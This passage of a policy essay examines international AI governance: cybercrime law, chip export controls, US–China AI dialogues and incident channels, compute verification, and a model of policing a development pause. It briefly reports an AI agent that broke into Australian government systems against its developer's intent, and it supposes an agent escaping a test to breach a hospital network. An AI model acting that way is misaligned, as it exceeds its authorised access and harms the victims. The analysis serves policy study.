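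The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is more relevant, because both Australia and the United States belong to it. Its members must make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and without permission, and must help one another investigate, so Australia could ask for American help. But OpenAI says its models took actions the company did not intend. If no person intended the break-in, the convention doesn't oblige either country to treat it as a crime. The convention also doesn't require a company to warn a foreign government. Australia has set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone broke Australian law and whether that law suits AI agents. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, had raised similar questions after the break-in at Hugging Face.

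Aviation shows what a better procedure might look like. According to Finlay, the UN aviation agency, established in 1944, replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework. Every aircraft on an international flight has a nationality and displays its registration. If it crashes abroad, the country where it crashed investigates, and the country of registration can send an observer. But an AI agent that enters a foreign system may carry no sign of who is running it, so the victim often doesn't know which government to call.

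After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, the Soviet government kept silent until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states had adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. A similar treaty for AI would also need companies to tell governments about accidents, because governments can't report accidents they don't know about.

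The Australian case exposed a gap in the rules, which isn't erosion by itself. Chernobyl suggests that an accident can even lead to new rules. But repeated break-ins could greatly weaken the existing rule against attacking other governments' computers. If governments got used to hearing that an AI agent had acted on its own, a state that hacked a rival on purpose could give the same excuse, and the victim would struggle to disprove it. The United States would strengthen the rule if it helped Australia investigate and made companies report such incidents quickly.

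### Export controls as a test case

People who value open trade see American chip controls as eroding the international order, while those who fear the spread of dangerous AI see them as the beginning of a new rule. WTO rules forbid most restrictions on exports, with an exception for essential security interests, for example when the goods supply armed forces or during an emergency in international relations. The United States argues that each country decides for itself when its security is at stake. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and found that judges could check whether the conditions for the exception were met. China filed a complaint against the chip controls in December 2022. Even if China won, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

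The other interpretation compares chips with uranium. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also restricts trade, and most people consider it part of the international order. But the chip controls have more in common with CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to communist countries during the Cold War:

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | CoCom | American chip controls |
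|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Any state without nuclear weapons | The Soviet bloc and China | China and a few other adversaries |
| Did the main rival help write the rules? | Yes, the Soviet Union did | No | No |
| What do restricted states get in return? | Help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks | Nothing | Nothing by right |
| Who checks compliance? | International inspectors | Member governments | Mainly the US government |

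Non-proliferation rules can start with a few countries. In the 1970s, seven countries that sold nuclear equipment began to coordinate their export rules, and dozens have joined them since. Pax Silica's shared definition of sensitive technologies could develop in the same way. But the Soviet Union was among the original seven, while China, the country Pax Silica's partners worry about most, is outside the group.

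The administration's own decisions also make it hard to see the controls as a non-proliferation measure. It abandoned the diffusion rule, the closest the controls had come to a worldwide system, and allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Governments don't usually sell a rival materials that they believe could help kill millions of people. The controls also don't stop a developer from publishing a dangerous open-weight model, which would spread the capability far more quickly than a shipment of chips would.

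The chip controls therefore look like a tool of rivalry, with a legitimate exception as the pretext. They may still be wise, since a country can have good reasons to keep military technology from a rival. But they erode the international order if the exception keeps growing. The ten signatories affirmed in San Francisco that "economic security is fundamental to national security". If that is true in general, a government could use the security exception to defend restrictions on steel, batteries or almost anything else its economy depends on, and the rule would prohibit very little.

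In July, Xi opposed stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). But his own government has done much the same, requiring licences for exports of several rare earths in 2025 and blocking Meta's purchase of Manus in 2026. When the two largest trading powers both rely on the exception, smaller countries have little reason to expect the rule to protect them.

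### Whether AI rivalry is a cause or a symptom

The order was already weakening before governments paid much attention to AI. In 2019, WTO appeals stopped, the United States and Russia abandoned their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Washington put Huawei on its trade blacklist. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months before ChatGPT appeared. In January 2026, Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international organisations, most of which had nothing to do with AI. On this view, the United States rejects UN rules on AI because it now rejects UN rules on many subjects, and its chip controls are part of a wider rivalry with China that would exist without AI.

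Countries other than the United States and China also stand in the way of WTO reform. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) criticises a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries for having nothing positive to say about agreements among only some WTO members, although two-thirds of the group have joined one such agreement. Their opposition to these agreements makes the WTO harder to reform and has little to do with AI competition.

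Other parts of the order are growing, however. A UN treaty to protect marine life on the high seas took effect in January 2026 with 81 parties. By 23 September it had 100, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026), which suggests that international cooperation is not failing everywhere. dpa-AFX's *International Marine Protection Treaty Comes Into Force* (2026) notes that China had ratified the treaty when it took effect and the United States had not. But the United States never joined the 1982 law of the sea convention either, so its absence is weak evidence of recent decline.

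Several indicators could help to separate the two explanations:

| Indicator | Expected if AI rivalry causes much of the damage | Expected if it is mainly a symptom | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| When rules began to fail | Mostly after 2022 | Well before 2022 | Favours symptom |
| Which rules fail | Those on chips, computing and cyberattacks fail faster than others | Rules on most subjects fail at a similar rate | Mixed: the high seas treaty is growing, but trade and arms control were already failing |
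| What the United States rejects | Mainly limits on AI | International commitments of many kinds | Favours symptom |
| What happens when trade relations improve | AI restrictions stay or tighten | AI restrictions loosen along with tariffs | Mixed: Washington suspended one rule after trade talks in 2025 and tightened others in 2026 |

The most useful test of AI rivalry's effect would be to compare how well governments comply with rulings on different subjects. Suppose that in 2020 they obeyed 80% of trade rulings against them, both on AI-related goods and on other goods. If by 2030 they obeyed 70% of rulings on other goods but only 50% of those on chips and computing, a general decline could explain ten points of the thirty-point fall on chips and computing. The other twenty would need a separate explanation, and AI rivalry would be an obvious candidate. This method would probably underestimate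 the effect of AI, because a government that gets away with ignoring a ruling on chips may ignore the next one on steel.

For now, the wider decline explains the American attitude to the UN better than AI rivalry does. It explains the November rule on rented chips less well. Washington released that rule three days before Trump was due to meet Xi, despite good diplomatic reasons to wait, and aimed it specifically at the computing power needed for frontier AI.

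## What rivals have agreed and what they could verify

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other about accidents and, according to an American official, to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not agreed to limit how capable their AI systems may become, and neither has to let the other check whether it is keeping its promises.

### The agreements so far

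U.S. and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Sun, 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, calls this their first substantive joint statement on the dangers of AI to national security (Sullivan, 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*).

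Direct talks then stopped for two years, and Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, according to the newsletter aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Officials held the first session in September during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The trade talks give the AI dialogue a regular place to meet, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

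When Xi visited Washington on 25 September, the US and China agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's text, which describes a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the same two arrangements but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and said that both sides had agreed to use this name, though the Chinese text kept "AI". Since Washington now uses SI for AI in general, the texts probably cover the same systems. But an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could read the American wording literally and argue that an ordinary AI agent was not a superintelligence.

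*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel for AI incidents, or what each side would tell the other. The White House gave no starting date, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two countries also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

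Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month or the presidents' conversation replaced it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them.

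The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting depends on Bessent's word. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. Only the first wording would cover a drone that picks out a truck and fires on it. Xi's published remark was a more general call for cooperation to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

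The 2024 statement is narrow but on the record. The 2026 understanding is much broader, though either government could later deny what it meant.

### How an incident channel would work

If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could warn Beijing only if the company had told Washington. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The companies' accord with the White House is voluntary, so it can't impose that requirement. Without a requirement, a company may delay, as OpenAI did when it waited 30 days to tell Australia about its agent's break-in.

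The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online system in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian break-in would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold could produce many minor warnings, but it would also give officials practice with the channel, which they might otherwise use for the first time in a severe crisis.

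Someone competent must also receive the warning. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at its existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks a warning about an incident that affects the command of nuclear weapons should reach both countries' leaders quickly. A useful warning about the hospital would include the time of the break-in and the network addresses the agent used, so Chinese engineers could check them against their own records.

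Beijing might still suspect a deliberate attack. But a warning is much more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything than if it follows an accusation, because an attacker would be unlikely to draw attention to an operation that was still secret. A duty to report quickly would therefore make warnings more believable as well as more useful.

Triolo says whether the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information. A warning might reveal an unknown software flaw or the capabilities of a company's unreleased model. The sender could leave out the model's design and describe only what the victim needs to repair, but it would still have to trust the other government not to exploit the flaw elsewhere.

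Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body to settle these details. It would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, set procedures for warnings and review incidents. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Its working groups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Godek and Elmgren think such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

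### What each kind of promise requires

Checking a promise to attend a meeting is easy. Other promises concern events inside laboratories, command centres or data centres:

| Promise | US–China example | What the other side would have to observe | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| To talk | The dialogue | Whether officials attend | Very easy |
| To notify | The incident channel | Incidents that nobody reported | Possible if the victim notices a break-in, very hard if the accident stays inside a laboratory |
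| To refrain from a use | Humans in major military decisions | How armed forces set up and use their software | Very hard |
| To limit development | None | Chips, data centres, training runs and research | Feasible for large training runs, very hard for research |

A more ambitious promise can be easier to check than a modest one. To verify that humans stay involved in military decisions, American inspectors would need access to Chinese command systems, which Beijing would not allow under present conditions. Even if they watched an exercise in which an officer approved every attack, the armed forces could change the software the next day. A promise to limit large data centres would be easier to check, because these sites need so much equipment, electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide.

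A government can have reasons to keep a promise that nobody can verify. For example, neither the United States nor China wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war. Verification matters most when breaking a promise would bring a large advantage, as it might if both countries agreed to stop developing more capable AI.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

An agreement to limit AI development needs rules, an institution to enforce them and technical means of checking compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines the technical means. In a common approach it describes, the parties choose a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation or a processing speed above which a violation becomes possible, and then verify all the computing power above it. The agreement must also specify which chips it covers. The paper leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors,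 and it doesn't assess whether governments would accept the intrusion that verification involves.

In practice, each country would declare its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors would compare the declarations with factories' production records and count the chips in data centres. They would also check what the chips were being used for, because a data centre that serves customers by day could train a new model at night.

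According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could begin on-site inspections now. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a model, since it combines records of nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. But inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Stronger checks would include short-notice visits, tests that destroy sample chips and continuous monitoring for deliberate deception. The experts who proposed that level of assurance say it is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

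The count would have to be very accurate. Suppose a country has 10 million chips similar to Nvidia's H100, and inspectors lose track of 1% of them. Under the same speed assumptions as the earlier example of rented chips, the missing 100,000 could do as much computation in about five months as xAI used to train Grok 4. They would be hard to hide in one place because they would need 140 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. But 1,000 chips would need only 1.4 megawatts, which many ordinary factories use, and in three and a half months they could do as much computation as DeepSeek used to train V3.1.

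Beijing would have more reason than Washington to distrust the chip count. The United States has so many more chips that omitting 100,000 from its records could go unnoticed, whereas the same number would be a noticeable part of China's supply.

Concealed research is an even harder problem, because a small team can look for better training methods with few chips, which leaves inspectors little to count. If the team found a method that needed a tenth of the computation, its country could match Grok 4 in five months with 10,000 chips instead of 100,000. A threshold that was safe when the parties signed the agreement would then be too high. The parties could lower it every year, but each would have to guess what the other had discovered in secret.

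Verification also carries risks for the country that accepts it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists who study arms control, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Inspectors who know where every large data centre is, and how its power and cooling work, also know how to sabotage it. They might learn trade secrets too. China would have to show foreigners its chip factories while the United States was trying to hold back its chip industry.

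### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Even with perfect chip counts, a country might not be able to respond to a violation in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this problem using a model in which a leading country and a follower both pause AI development. A proposal from the AI Futures Project partly prompted the paper. Under that proposal, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, inspectors would count chips, and training would be allowed only in audited data centres.

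In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and advances by doing its own research and copying the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Both figures are inputs from the AI Futures Project. To fit them, Gan has to assume that copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

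During the pause, both countries continue safety research and keep installing chips. Computing power doubles every six months, but because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only every year. If the follower breaks the agreement after two years, it has four times its original research capacity and catches up in 5.7 months. Neither country's AI has improved in the meantime, but the leader now has less than half as long to discover the violation and restart its own programme.

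Gan then asks when both countries would still want the agreement. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond effectively. A country caught cheating in time gets only 1, because the other restarts and they race. If p is the chance of being caught in time, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p. This is no better than keeping the pause if p is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

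Monitoring produces evidence of a violation at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is about 0.383. A country that has half as long to respond therefore needs twice as much monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from pausing together instead of racing:

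| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both still agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. That is far short of the five years in the AI Futures Project's proposal. Other assumptions change the date a great deal:

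| Change to the example | Last month in which both would still agree |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

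In the last case, the follower is still six months behind but can catch up in 4.4 months because it relies on its own research instead of copying. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible again. Chip controls would limit China's computing power and so give the United States longer to respond if China cheated, but they also make Beijing more suspicious of American proposals.

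The dates are illustrative because Gan has no evidence of how much the two governments value each outcome. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to surpass human experts in every field. The follower would therefore have little reason to cheat if only finishing first mattered.

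Monitoring good enough to deter cheating would still often fail to stop a country that cheated anyway. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, that country would succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared permanent defeat might want much better odds of catching a rival in time.

Greater danger doesn't necessarily make the agreement easier to keep. Gan also uses the risks from the underlying scenario, in which a race from the start has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At those risks, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the leader's threat to restart it believable, but monitoring becomes too expensive a little over four months later.

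During the pause, the follower's catch-up time shortens only because both countries keep adding chips, so a limit on new chips would keep it from shortening. The model doesn't include such a limit, which would be costly for companies that have planned hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Inspectors would already be counting chips, though, so they would need few additional powers to check compliance.

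### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Sceptics can explain all of the US–China agreements by how little each government had to give up. Holding talks committed them to little, neither wanted a computer to decide on nuclear war, and neither has yet had to send an embarrassing warning. Bessent said that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with the two countries' competition. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the two countries can achieve. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any real restraint harder to accept. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

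The Seabed Treaty of 1971 supports the sceptics. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries agreed not to place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where neither superpower had any important plans to put them. The treaty didn't cover missile submarines, which both were building in large numbers. The countries kept their promise, but the treaty did very little to slow the arms race.

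However, a promise that requires little when it is made can become valuable later. In 2024 there was no pressure to give AI control over nuclear weapons. If faster missiles or better sensors create that pressure in ten years, officials who oppose it can cite their president's commitment. Sullivan admits that the statement may sound like an easy diplomatic win. Aisafetychina's newsletter links it to the Geneva talks earlier that year, which is some evidence that talks can lead to commitments, although this was a modest one because neither side had to give anything up.

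The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a better precedent for gradual progress. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, largely because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. In 1990 they agreed on detailed rules for inspections and measurements, and the treaty came into force. Better relations at the end of the Cold War also contributed, but the two countries would still have needed a way to measure the explosions.

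The AI agreements have so far followed the pattern of the Seabed Treaty more closely. Officials do have to learn how to work together, as those who expect small steps to lead to larger ones argue, and they could use an incident channel to practise exchanging technical information under pressure. They would not learn from it how to count chips or detect a hidden training run. For that, American and Chinese engineers could test monitoring equipment at one data centre in each country that holds no important secrets. The test would not limit anyone's AI, so it should be fairly easy to accept. If it halved the cost of monitoring, it would extend the possible pause in Gan's example by about 13 months.
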